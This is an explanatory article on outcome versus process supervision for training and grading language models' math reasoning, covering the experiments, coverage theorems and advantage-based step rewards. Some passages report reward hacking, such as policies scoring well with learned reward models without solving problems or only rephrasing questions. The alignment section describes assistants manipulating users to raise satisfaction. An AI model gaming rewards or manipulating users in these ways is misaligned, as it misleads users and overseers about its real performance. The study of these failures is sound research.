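# Do We Need to Verify Step by Step? The Theory of Outcome and Process Supervision

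## Outcome and process supervision, and the experiment that favoured step labels

Language models usually solve mathematics problems in written steps. A developer who wants to improve such a model can give feedback on only the final result of each attempt (outcome supervision) or on every step (process supervision). A program can often check a final answer at almost no cost, while step labels have traditionally required people to read solutions line by line, so step labels are worth collecting only if they improve the model enough to justify the extra expense.

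In 2023 researchers at OpenAI published an experiment in which step labels clearly outperformed outcome labels. In 2025 Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie proved that, under stated conditions, learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from steps. Whether the two results conflict depends a good deal on what the experiment measured.

### One solution, two sets of labels

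Take the equation 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5, whose solution is x = 11, and suppose a model writes these four lines:

| Step | What the model writes | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x − 6 = 2x + 5 | correct |
| 2 | x − 6 = 5 | correct |
| 3 | x = 5 − 6 | incorrect |
| 4 | x = −1 | incorrect, or no label |

Outcome supervision gives this attempt a single label, "incorrect", because −1 is not 11. Process supervision labels each step, as in the right-hand column, which also shows where the mistake is. Step 4 follows correctly from a false line, and research teams differ in how they handle such steps. Some mark everything after the first mistake as incorrect, while others stop labelling there.

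Now suppose the model had written x + 6 = 5 at step 2 and then, with another slip, x = 5 + 6 at step 3. The two errors cancel and the answer is 11. The outcome label is "correct", although the reasoning fails at step 2. Such a solution is a false positive, and outcome labels based on the final answer cannot reveal it.

The theory uses terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it tries. The state is the problem together with the steps written so far, and an action is the next step. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; here the policy is the language model. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one complete attempt, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps in it, which is 4 in the example. Outcome supervision provides one number per trajectory, while process supervision provides up to H.

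Developers often train a second model, a reward model, to predict these judgements so that it can grade solutions nobody has labelled. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores a whole solution, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step.

The kind of label a developer collects does not determine the kind of reward model that results, though the literature often treats the two as one. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025), for instance, defines outcome and process reward models (PRMs) by their training labels. But a model can learn to grade steps without being trained on step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward model that writes a verdict on each step and another on the whole solution. Only the verdict on the whole solution affects its reward in training, yet the step verdicts then serve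 as step labels. The theory adds another way to get step scores from outcomes, through advantage functions. A developer can also grade a whole solution with a PRM by multiplying its step scores. So the claim that outcome supervision is enough is about the training data, and a system trained on outcome labels may or may not grade steps.

### A near tie on grade-school problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) ran the first comprehensive comparison of outcome and process supervision. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong. They also used human raters to measure trace error, which is how often a solution with the right final answer contained at least one wrong step.

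Their most outcome-based model learned from its own attempts that reached the right answer, while their most process-based model learned to imitate solutions written by people. With a majority vote over 96 attempts per problem, final-answer error was 23.5% for the outcome-based model and 22.3% for the process-based one, and trace error was 19.8% and 11.4%. When an ORM chose among the attempts instead, final-answer error fell to 16.6% and 14.8%, and trace error to 12.4% and 4.4%. Replacing the ORM with a PRM changed the process-based model's figures only slightly, to 14.1% and 3.5%.

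The trace figures are noisy. The 19.8% is an average over raters, and it would be 7.9% if both raters had to agree on an error and 31.7% if one were enough. Still, one solution shows the kind of failure clearly. The model reasoned that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are two days in a day, yet it correctly answered that he needs 12 masks for two days.

Uesato and colleagues also found that their ORM, trained only on final-answer labels, agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels 77%. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. Training the policy against this ORM, rather than directly against final answers, cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other fields, bad behaviour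 can improve the outcome. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings.

### The OpenAI experiment

The DeepMind team had trained its PRM on only 1,560 labelled solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with a more capable base model (GPT-4 before any training on human feedback), harder problems and far more step labels. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition questions with checkable answers.

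A fixed model, the generator, wrote solutions with one step per line. Human labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers repeatedly retrained the process reward model (PRM) as labels came in. They mostly showed labellers "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM rated highly but whose final answer was wrong, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. As a result of this selection, only about 14% of the labelled solutions reach the correct answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct.

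For most of the data, labellers stopped at the first incorrect step. Lightman and colleagues chose this rule partly to keep the comparison fair. For a correct solution, both kinds of supervision then indicate that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both indicate that there is a mistake, and process supervision also gives its location. The rule also keeps human effort comparable, because without an answer key, a person can only establish that a solution is wrong by finding a mistake in it. But MATH does have an answer key, so in this experiment the outcome labels required almost no human effort, unlike the step labels.

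The PRM learned to predict the label of each step. To rank whole solutions, the researchers needed one score per solution, and they took the probability that every step is correct, computed as a product:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_H

where p_h is the PRM's probability that step h is correct. One doubtful step drags the whole score down. Length does too: ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, and thirty such steps give 0.55. The researchers acknowledged this slight bias against long solutions, but taking the lowest step score instead made little difference (77.6% of problems solved, against 78.2% with the product).

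Lightman and colleagues tested each reward model by best-of-N selection. The generator writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and a program checks that solution's final answer. The test set was 500 MATH problems; the other 4,500 from the original test set had gone into the training data. They report that with 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM's choice was right on 78.2% of problems and the ORM's on 72.4%. Taking the most common answer, without a reward model, solved 69.6%. The PRM's lead widened as N grew. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM got slightly worse with more solutions, since a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that it can score too highly.

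The ranking held on 234 questions from recent Advanced Placement science and calculus exams and American high-school mathematics competitions, all released after OpenAI assembled the pretraining data. With 100 solutions per question, the PRM solved 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The ORM's small lead over voting came entirely from the competition questions. It did worse than voting on all three Advanced Placement subjects. The largest gap was 11 points in calculus, but that is a difference of only five questions out of 45.

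### What the step labels contributed

The six-point gap on MATH reflects differences in training data as well as the effect of step labels. The ORM was trained on 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem, while the PRM was trained on solutions chosen for being deceptive. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger, and the two sets did not overlap. Training the ORM on the PRM's solutions would have been no fairer, because nearly all of them were wrong. The final-answer check also marked solutions as correct when their errors cancelled out, which led the ORM to produce false positives.

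Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison with small models, which had used roughly 200 times less compute in pretraining. Human labels for it would have cost too much, so the large PRM did the labelling. The researchers drew between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and trained reward models on identical solutions with different labels:

- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first step it rejected;
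- one outcome label from the large PRM, "correct" only if it accepted every step;
- one outcome label from the final-answer check.

The large PRM's outcome labels beat the final-answer check noticeably. Both are outcome supervision, and they differ mainly over solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, so the gap is the harm done by these false positives. Step labels in turn beat the large PRM's outcome labels at every size of training set. Both sets of labels came from the same model and covered the same solutions, and the step labels added only the location of the first mistake. This comparison is the paper's cleanest evidence that step information helps. The evidence is limited because the large PRM had itself learned from step labels, and the experiment shows how well small models learn to reproduce its judgements. In the same set-up, choosing deceptive solutions to label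 gave an estimated gain of about 2.6 times as much progress per label as choosing at random.

The researchers explain the advantage by credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of an attempt caused it to fail. An ORM has to infer from many failed solutions where each went wrong. This is especially slow on hard problems, where most attempts contain an error and another "incorrect" label adds little information. If 95 attempts in 100 fail, learning that one more has failed provides about 0.07 bits, while learning which of ten equally likely steps contains its first error provides 3.3 bits. They explain the DeepMind result in the same way. In their small-scale data, a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and step labels do better only as their number grows.

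The OpenAI team's result concerns how to train a grader that picks among finished solutions. The team deliberately left training the generator by reinforcement learning as a natural next step, so the result does not show that a policy trained on step rewards would end up better than one trained on outcomes. That comparison is closer to the question the later theory addresses.

### The alignment argument

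Part of the interest in process supervision came from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is more likely to produce reasoning people can follow, because it directly rewards reasoning they endorse. Outcome supervision rewards whatever leads to a good result, and in the worst case a model learns to exploit the gap between the measured result and the intended one. Uesato and colleagues had made a related point about tampering. An assistant trained on users' overall satisfaction is rewarded for steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, a later change in their preferences doesn't increase the reward for that action. They noted that this requires raters who understand the task. For example, judging each decision in a chip's layout takes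 an expert, even though anyone can measure the chip's power consumption.

Safer methods often reduce performance, and researchers call this loss an alignment tax. Because step labels had improved performance, the OpenAI team wrote of a "negative alignment tax", which would encourage developers to adopt the safer method voluntarily. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), qualified the claim with "at least in the math domain". The tax was also negative only for selecting solutions. The experiment trained no policy, so it could not show whether process supervision makes a model's own reasoning sounder. The DeepMind trace-error figures are more direct evidence on that question.

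### Practice since then

For training policies, the field has since largely turned to outcome rewards rather than step labels. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning on outcomes. For each question, the policy wrote 16 answers. A rule-based check rewarded correct final answers, using test cases for code, and a second reward covered only the format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

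The DeepSeek team had tried PRMs and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labelling may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, heavy training leads a policy to score well with a learned reward model without solving the problem (reward hacking), so the developer must keep retraining the reward model. The third objection also applied to learned ORMs, and the team used neither kind of model for reasoning tasks. They acknowledged that PRMs are good at reranking finished answers, the task on which the OpenAI team had tested them.

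Outcome-only training also has a weakness. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so if every answer fails, the differences are zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. For a question that the policy solves 5% of the time, a group of 16 fails completely 44% of the time. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters failed in this way on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass of GRPO. The paper compared outcome rewards, a PRM's score as the only reward, and a mixed scheme that uses the PRM only when all attempts fail. The table gives the percentage of problems solved; MATH-500 is the OpenAI team's set of 500 test problems.

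| Reward in training | GSM8K, 1.5B model | MATH-500, 1.5B model | GSM8K, 7B model | MATH-500, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check | 71.1 | 39.8 | 92.3 | 61.7 |
| PRM score alone | 31.2 | 14.2 | 92.0 | 61.0 |
| Check, with PRM if all attempts fail | 72.1 | 41.6 | 92.3 | 62.3 |

The small model's collapse under the PRM's score fits DeepSeek's complaint. In a separate run on hard problems, the PRM's scores rose while the share of correct answers stayed almost flat. The mixed scheme gained little on these two benchmarks but more on others. On a set of competition problems, for example, the 1.5B model scored 27.7% with it, against 15.1%. But a different outcome-only variant of GRPO beat the mixed scheme on MATH-500 with the same model, reaching 44.4%, so the choice of algorithm mattered at least as much as the step scores on that benchmark.

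Step rewards look much better when they do not come from a learned model. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K and rewarded each step that matched a calculation in the reference solution. The model reached 63.7% accuracy with these step rewards, against 53.8% with outcome rewards. A blend weighted 90% towards the steps scored 61.1%, and one weighted 90% towards the outcome scored 49.3%, below outcome reward alone. This step reward is hard to exploit, but it requires a worked solution to every training problem. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the step-trained model's solutions were logically well formed, against 40% for the outcome-trained model, although the abstract claims that step rewards gave better traces. The step-trained model tended to pad its solutions with extra steps.

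The OpenAI team had left open whether their findings would carry over to other fields, and the evidence from data analysis is discouraging for off-the-shelf PRMs. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) used a 72-billion-parameter PRM built for mathematics to choose among 16 attempts at data-analysis tasks. It picked a correct attempt 29.1% of the time, compared with 38.0% for a majority vote. It missed code that ran without errors but gave wrong results, and it penalised harmless trial and error. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter PRM for data analysis that could run code to check a step, and it reached 40.9%. When they used its scores for half of the reward in reinforcement learning, the policy solved 78.7% of one benchmark and 64.8% of another, in both cases more than with outcome rewards alone.

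## Why total rewards can be enough: the coverage theorem

When step labels beat outcome labels in an experiment, the cause may be the training method rather than the information in the labels. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies the information on its own. Two learners receive the same n trajectories, all produced by one behaviour policy. One also receives the reward of every step, and the other receives only the sum of those rewards. Learning is offline, so neither can collect more data. Each must output a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best available. The question is how many more trajectories the second learner needs.

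### Two measures of coverage

An offline learner can judge a policy only if the data contain enough of what that policy would do. The theory measures this with ratios of probabilities. Write μ for the behaviour policy and π for the target policy, the one the learner wants to evaluate. Let d_h(s, a) be the probability that a policy is in state s and takes action a at step h, and let d(τ) be the probability that it produces the whole trajectory τ. Then

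C_sa(π) = the largest value of d_h^π(s, a) / d_h^μ(s, a), over all steps, states and actions

C_traj(π) = the largest value of d^π(τ) / d^μ(τ), over all trajectories

The papers call both quantities "concentrability"; the plainer names are state-action coverage and trajectory coverage. A large value means poor coverage.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, with two actions (left and right) and a single state at each step, so earlier choices don't affect later states. At each step, the behaviour policy independently goes left with probability 1/2 and the target policy goes left with probability 1, so C_sa is 2. The target's whole trajectory, twenty lefts in a row, has probability 1/2^20 under the behaviour policy, so C_traj is 2^20, or 1,048,576. In a dataset of 10,000 trajectories, each step has about 5,000 examples of going left, but the chance that the target's trajectory appears at least once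 is about 1%.

Researchers had reason to think that learning from outcomes must depend on the larger number. A total reward labels a whole trajectory, and the obvious way to carry an estimate from one policy to another is to reweight each trajectory by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. That ratio is a product of H step ratios, so it can grow exponentially with H. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, suspect that this worry is why a simple method of fitting whole trajectories had received so little attention.

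In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) gave a formal result about learning from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. They constructed problems with ordinary step rewards and good state-action coverage in which the learner's error does not shrink however many comparisons it gets. They concluded that feedback on trajectories is intrinsically harder to learn from than feedback on steps. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still cites their work for the view that trajectory coverage is "essential".

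The 20-step example suggests that the larger number is too pessimistic. There are over a million possible trajectories, but their totals depend on only 21 unknown numbers: the total for going right throughout, and the gain or loss from switching to left at each of the 20 steps. If there is no noise, the totals of 21 well-chosen trajectories determine the totals of all the others, including the one the target policy produces. This works because the rewards add up. When actions change the later states, it is much less obvious that relatively few trajectories are still enough.

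### From totals to step rewards

Jia and colleagues turn outcome data into step data and then use existing methods. Their procedure has four parts:

1. Split the trajectories into two halves.
2. On the first half, choose a function r̂ that assigns a reward to every state and action. The choice comes from a fixed class of candidates, R, and uses least squares: r̂ minimises the squared difference between the sum of its step rewards along each trajectory and the observed total.
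3. Label every step in the second half with r̂.
4. Run any offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the second half, as if r̂ were the true reward.

Theorem 1 of the paper bounds the damage done by using r̂. Write J(π) for the true expected total reward of a policy and Ĵ(π) for its value under the fitted rewards. With totals scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

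|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √( C_sa(π) · log(|R|/δ) / n )

Here n is the number of trajectories in the first half and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. C_traj does not appear in the bound. To bring the error below ε, the learner needs a number of trajectories proportional to H³ · C_sa · log(|R|/δ) / ε², which is polynomial in the horizon H.

The final policy's shortfall is then at most the error of the offline algorithm in part 4 plus an error of this size. In the worst case, a learner with step rewards also needs at least C_sa/ε² trajectories, so the factor C_sa is not specific to outcome supervision. The basic version of the result requires the data to cover every policy the learner might choose. With a pessimistic algorithm, which gives lower scores to policies that the data cover poorly, covering the best policy is enough.

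The theorem rests on four premises:

- **Additive reward.** The outcome is a sum of step rewards, possibly with noise. An all-success outcome, which is a product, does not qualify.
- **A reward class that contains the truth.** One of the candidates in R must be the real reward function.
- **Markov states.** The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and the behaviour policy also chooses its actions from the current state alone.
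- **Coverage.** C_sa must be finite, and small enough for the bound to be useful.

The theorem requires the behaviour policy to be Markov. Suppose a task has two steps, with one state at each, and the data contain only left-left and right-right, in equal numbers. Each action appears half the time at each step, so C_sa is 2 for a policy that goes left and then right. But the learner is given only the total rewards for the two matched pairs, and these do not determine the total for left-right. A learner with step rewards could find it by adding the reward for left at the first step to the reward for right at the second. A Markov policy could not have produced these data, because the second action depends on the first. Zhan and colleagues allowed the data to follow any distribution over trajectories, so their lower bound does not contradict the theorem.

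### Why small errors on totals stay small

Least squares ensures that r̂ predicts totals well on trajectories like those in the data. The theorem needs it to do so on trajectories from a different policy. Let f(s, a) be the error of r̂ on one step, and let f(τ) be the sum of these errors along a trajectory. The central technical result, which Jia and colleagues call the Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma, is

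average of f(τ)² under π ≤ constant × H³ × C_sa(π) × average of f(τ)² under μ

An error of +0.5 early in a trajectory and one of −0.5 later cancel, leaving the total correct. If another policy could join the early part of one trajectory to the late part of a different one, two errors of the same sign might add up and make the total badly wrong. The proof rules this out, except on rare states.

By the Markov property, what happens before a trajectory reaches a given state s is independent of what happens after. Among trajectories through s, the variance of the total error is therefore the variance of the error accumulated before s plus the variance of the error accumulated after it. If s appears often in the data and the total error is nearly always small, both parts must be nearly constant. So there is some number b(s) such that trajectories arrive at s with an accumulated error close to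 b(s), whichever route they took, and then accumulate about −b(s) over the remaining steps.

The same holds at the next state, s′. A step from s to s′ must then have an error of about b(s′) − b(s), since otherwise the trajectories passing through that step would have large total errors. Now let the target policy follow any path through such states. Its errors add up to

[b(s₂) − b(s₁)] + [b(s₃) − b(s₂)] + … + [b(end) − b(s_H)] = b(end) − b(s₁)

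and both remaining terms are about zero, because no error has accumulated at the start and none remains at the end. The target policy may combine steps in a way that no trajectory in the data ever did, and the errors still cancel.

Some states and steps behave differently, but they must be rare in the data because each produces large total errors. The target policy visits any of them at most C_sa times as often as the behaviour policy does. Summing the risk of visiting one over H steps gives a factor of H · C_sa. Small deviations can also accumulate across steps, which multiplies the error by up to H and the squared error by up to H², so the combined factor is H³ · C_sa.

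The original proof multiplies H³ · C_sa by a loose constant, 7,425. In the 20-step example, this gives a bound of about 119 million, far more than the trajectory coverage of about one million. In tasks of this kind, the lemma's bound is smaller than the trajectory coverage only from 29 steps upwards. The lemma was valuable because it showed that the growth is polynomial.

Yuan and colleagues found a much shorter proof with a better bound. They look at the error that the behaviour policy can still expect to accumulate from each state onwards. Each step then contributes a surprise: the error on that step, plus the change in the error still expected. Given everything that came before, a surprise averages zero under the behaviour policy. Surprises at different steps are therefore uncorrelated, and the average squared total is simply the sum of their average squares plus a term for the starting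 state. Large surprises cannot offset each other in that sum. And because each involves only a single step, moving to another policy costs only that step's coverage. The result is

(average of f(τ) under π)² ≤ H × C_sa(π) × average of f(τ)² under μ

This controls the square of the average error, which is all that a policy's value requires, instead of the average squared error. Using it in the proof of Theorem 1 would reduce H^(3/2) to H^(1/2). For the 20-step example, it gives a factor of 40. A tighter form of the bound gives 21, which some patterns of error reach.

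Yuan and colleagues also built a training method on the lemma. It adjusts a language model's own scores for each token so that their sum over a whole answer agrees with the outcome reward. With one attempt per problem, a 7-billion-parameter model came within 1.3 percentage points of GRPO's average score on six mathematics benchmarks. GRPO used four attempts per problem. The experiment is evidence that fitting totals is practical, but it did not test whether step rewards would have done better.

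### Correct values without the faulty step

The fitted function r̂ assigns a reward to every step, so it looks like a process reward model. But the theorem guarantees only that it values policies correctly. Suppose a sound step in a four-step solution earns 0.25 and a faulty one earns 0, and suppose r̂ adds c = 0.25 to every reward at step 1 and subtracts 0.25 from every reward at step 2. For an attempt whose only fault is at step 1, the rewards are:

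| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Fitted reward | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Anyone reading the fitted rewards as step grades would blame step 2. More data would not help, because the two functions give the same total on every possible trajectory. Each policy therefore has the same value under both functions, and maximising either one gives the same best policy. The shift can also depend on the state a step leads to, and then the fitted rewards can be wrong even about which of two actions in the same state earned more at that step.

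This removes much of the apparent conflict with the OpenAI experiment, in which the step labels contributed the location of the first mistake. Jia and colleagues proved that a learner can find a good policy without that information. A person who wants to know where a solution went wrong still needs more than r̂.

### Preferences instead of totals

Jia and colleagues extended the result to data in which a person only says which of two trajectories is better. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one trajectory rises with how much its total reward exceeds the other's, and they replace least squares with maximum likelihood. The bound again contains C_sa instead of C_traj, but it also grows exponentially with the range of the total reward, as is usual for this model. Under further assumptions, including deterministic transitions, a similar bound holds for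 direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

### The exact price for summed rewards

Theorem 1 gives only an upper bound on how much data outcome supervision needs, so it doesn't show how much of the dependence on H is unavoidable. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, answered this for summed rewards. Their algorithm fits the step rewards and a value function together, and evaluates each policy pessimistically. It needs about H⁴ · C_sa / ε² trajectories, where C_sa is defined for the best policy only. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on H⁴/ε² in general, apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier work proved a corresponding lower bound of H³/ε² for step rewards.

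If some method with step rewards attains H³/ε², learning from outcomes takes H times as many trajectories in the worst case. If no method does, the gap is smaller. For a 20-step task, outcomes therefore require up to about 20 times as many trajectories, which is a substantial increase but far less than a factor of a million.

Ren and Xie prove their lower bound on a chain similar to the 20-step example, with one state per step, two actions and C_sa of at most 2. The transitions are easy to learn, so the difficulty comes entirely from the labels. A rough calculation reproduces the H⁴. Suppose the better action at each step is worth δ more than the other. Totals range from 0 to H, so the noise in a label can be of order H, and averaging over n trajectories reduces it to about H/√n. If δ is no larger than that, the learner cannot reliably tell which action is better, so it chooses wrongly at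 a constant fraction of the steps and loses about H · δ, which can be as large as H²/√n. Setting that largest loss equal to ε gives n of about H⁴/ε².

The result of this calculation also depends heavily on how noisy the labels are. Labels have the noise assumed here when they are all-or-nothing, for instance H with a probability proportional to the true total and 0 otherwise. If the label were instead the sum of H independently noisy step rewards, its noise would be of order √H, and the same reasoning would give H³/ε² on this chain. A learner that received those step rewards separately would need only about H²/ε². The general H³/ε² bound for step rewards must therefore come from harder problems than the chain, and the comparison between H⁴ and H³ is between two worst cases.

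These powers of H are not directly comparable with the H^(3/2) in Theorem 1. Ren and Xie allow a reward of up to 1 per step, so totals lie between 0 and H, while Jia and colleagues scale totals to between 0 and 1. An error of ε on the first scale is an error of ε/H on the second, so on the second scale H⁴/ε² becomes H²/ε² and H³/ε² becomes H/ε². Theorem 1 also contains log |R|, which can also grow with H. On the chain, for example, there are 2^H possible patterns of better actions, so log |R| is proportional to H.

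In the conference proceedings abstract, Jia and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning from outcomes is "no more statistically difficult" than from process supervision, given standard coverage, which is more than these bounds support. In a revised abstract, they added "up to polynomial factors in horizon". They also inserted "if any" into the claim that the observed performance gap between the two kinds of supervision is due to the algorithms.

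## Advantage functions as step rewards

Step rewards fitted to total outcomes by least squares give the correct value for every policy, but they can penalize the wrong step. A developer who can generate new attempts can instead score steps by having a model finish a partial solution many times and counting how often it reaches the known answer.

### Scoring a step by its continuations

μ denotes whichever policy generates the continuations. The value function V(s) is the expected reward from following μ from state s onwards. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a in s and then following μ. The advantage function is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). When the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, V and Q are the probabilities of reaching a correct answer.

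Suppose a model has reached x − 6 = 5 while solving the earlier equation. With probability 0.8 it writes x = 5 + 6, which always leads to the right answer, and with probability 0.2 it writes x = 5 − 6, which never does. Then V is 0.8, and Q is 1 for the correct step and 0 for the faulty one, so the advantages are +0.2 and −0.8. They average to zero when weighted by how often the model takes each step, as advantages always do under the policy that defines them.

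In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a PRM on estimates of Q. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight continuations from each step of about 440,000 solutions, and a step counted as good if at least one continuation succeeded. The researchers also tested this labeling method on 160 steps they had graded by hand. Labels from four continuations by a 70-billion-parameter model were right 86% of the time, but accuracy fell with more continuations. They suspect false positives, which is plausible because a model that recovers from a faulty step 10% of the time has a 34% chance of at least one success in four continuations and a 57% chance in eight.

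Choosing among 256 solutions per problem from a 67-billion-parameter model, the PRM picked a correct one on 47.0% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 45.3% for an ORM and 45.4% for a majority vote. Reinforcement learning with the PRM's rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while an ORM's rewards raised it to 31.3%. Neither reward model used human labels, but the PRM used far more outcome labels. Labeling a ten-step solution for the PRM requires 80 continuations, each with its own answer check, while an ORM needs only one check.

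*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this computation with an algorithm called OmegaPRM, which finds the first mistake in a wrong solution by binary search. It runs eight continuations from the midpoint. If any succeeds, it searches the second half, and if all fail, it searches the first. A solution cut into 16 pieces takes about four tests instead of 16. The algorithm also keeps the continuations and searches them for mistakes. With the same amount of computation, it produced 15 million step labels, compared with 200,000 from testing every step.

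The researchers trained a PRM on 1.5 million of these labels and used it to weight the votes of 64 solutions per problem. This raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro model on MATH-500 from 51% with single attempts to 69.4%. Most of that gain came from voting, since an unweighted vote reached 67.2%. Weighting the votes with a PRM trained on OpenAI's human labels gave 67.6%.

Both methods need problems with known answers, and both measure the chance of success after a step, which isn't always a guide to whether the step is correct. A model may recover from a wrong step, or fail after a sound one because the rest of the problem is hard. Success rates also depend on how likely the model was to succeed before the step. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, a step that only restates the problem gets a score of 0.9, but its advantage is zero because it doesn't change the chance of success.

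### Why summed advantages keep the best policy

Jia and colleagues proved that the advantage function of any policy μ can replace the true reward without changing which policy is best. The Q-value of a step is its reward plus the expected value of the state it leads to. On average, therefore,

A(s_h, a_h) = r_h + V(s_{h+1}) − V(s_h)

Now add this up along a trajectory. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so what remains is the total reward, plus the value at the end, minus the value at the start. The value at the end is zero because there is no more reward to collect, and the value at the start is μ's own expected return, J(μ). For any policy π, then,

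expected sum of μ's advantages under π = J(π) − J(μ)

This is the performance difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. Since J(μ) does not depend on π, the policy with the largest total advantage also has the largest true return.

In practice the learner has only an estimate r̂ of the advantages. Theorem 6 of the paper covers this case. Let ε_stat bound the average squared error of r̂ over states and actions drawn from some distribution ν, and let ε_alg be the amount by which the learned policy falls short of the best one when r̂ is the reward. The true shortfall is then at most

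2H × √( C_sa(ν) · ε_stat ) + ε_alg

where C_sa(ν) compares ν with every possible policy, so ν must cover anything a policy might do. The factor of 2 arises because the proof swaps r̂ for the true advantages twice, once for the best policy and once for the learned one. The paper prints ε_stat outside the square root. But ε_stat bounds a squared error, and the steps of the proof put it inside. The difference is large when errors are small: an ε_stat of 0.0001 enters the bound as 0.01.

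The same cancellation underlies potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. A designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. If Φ is zero at the end, the additions change every trajectory's total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Shaping the true rewards with V as the potential gives the advantages.

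This makes the phrase "any policy" in the theorem less surprising. The argument would also work if the potential were the number of words written so far, reset to zero at the end, but rewards built on that potential would not show which steps are good. A step reward must at least preserve the best policy, but many uninformative rewards also do this.

### Why summed Q-values can fail

Success rates do not meet even this requirement when a learner adds them up. Jia and colleagues show this in Theorem 7 with a two-step problem. From the starting state, action 0 leads to state b and action 1 leads to state c, both with zero reward. In b, action 0 gives a reward of 1 and action 1 gives 0. In c, action 0 gives 2/3 and action 1 gives 1/2. The best policy goes to b and gets a total reward of 1.

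Let μ be a poor policy that goes to b and takes action 1 in both b and c. It earns 0 from b and would earn 1/2 from c, so its Q-values at the start are 0 for going to b and 1/2 for going to c. At the second step, an action's Q-value is its payment. Subtracting V gives first-step advantages of 0 for going to b and 1/2 for going to c. At the second step, the better action has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1 in b and 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 in c. The table gives the totals for each path, with the better action taken at the second step.

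| Path | True return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through b | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through c | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner that maximises the sum of Q-values goes to c and loses 1/3. The sum counts the rewards expected from c twice, once at the step into c and again at the step taken from it. The advantages add up to the true returns here because μ earns 0.

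The double counting gets worse in longer problems, where a policy can collect the same high success rate repeatedly. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) saw this happen when they rewarded steps with the Q-values of a strong model. The trained policy only rephrased the question and never solved it. This failure is not inevitable, since reinforcement learning produced gains in *Math-Shepherd*. The theorem also doesn't apply to ranking finished solutions, where Wang and colleagues used the lowest step score and Luo and colleagues used the product of the step scores.

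Advantages can also mislead a learner that compares them one step at a time. At the start of the two-step problem, going to c has an advantage of 1/2 and going to b has 0. A learner that always takes the step with the highest advantage goes to c and earns 2/3. This beats μ's return of 0, but the learner misses b in the first round because μ's advantages reflect how badly μ would act there. Recomputing the advantages for the improved policy would send the learner to b.

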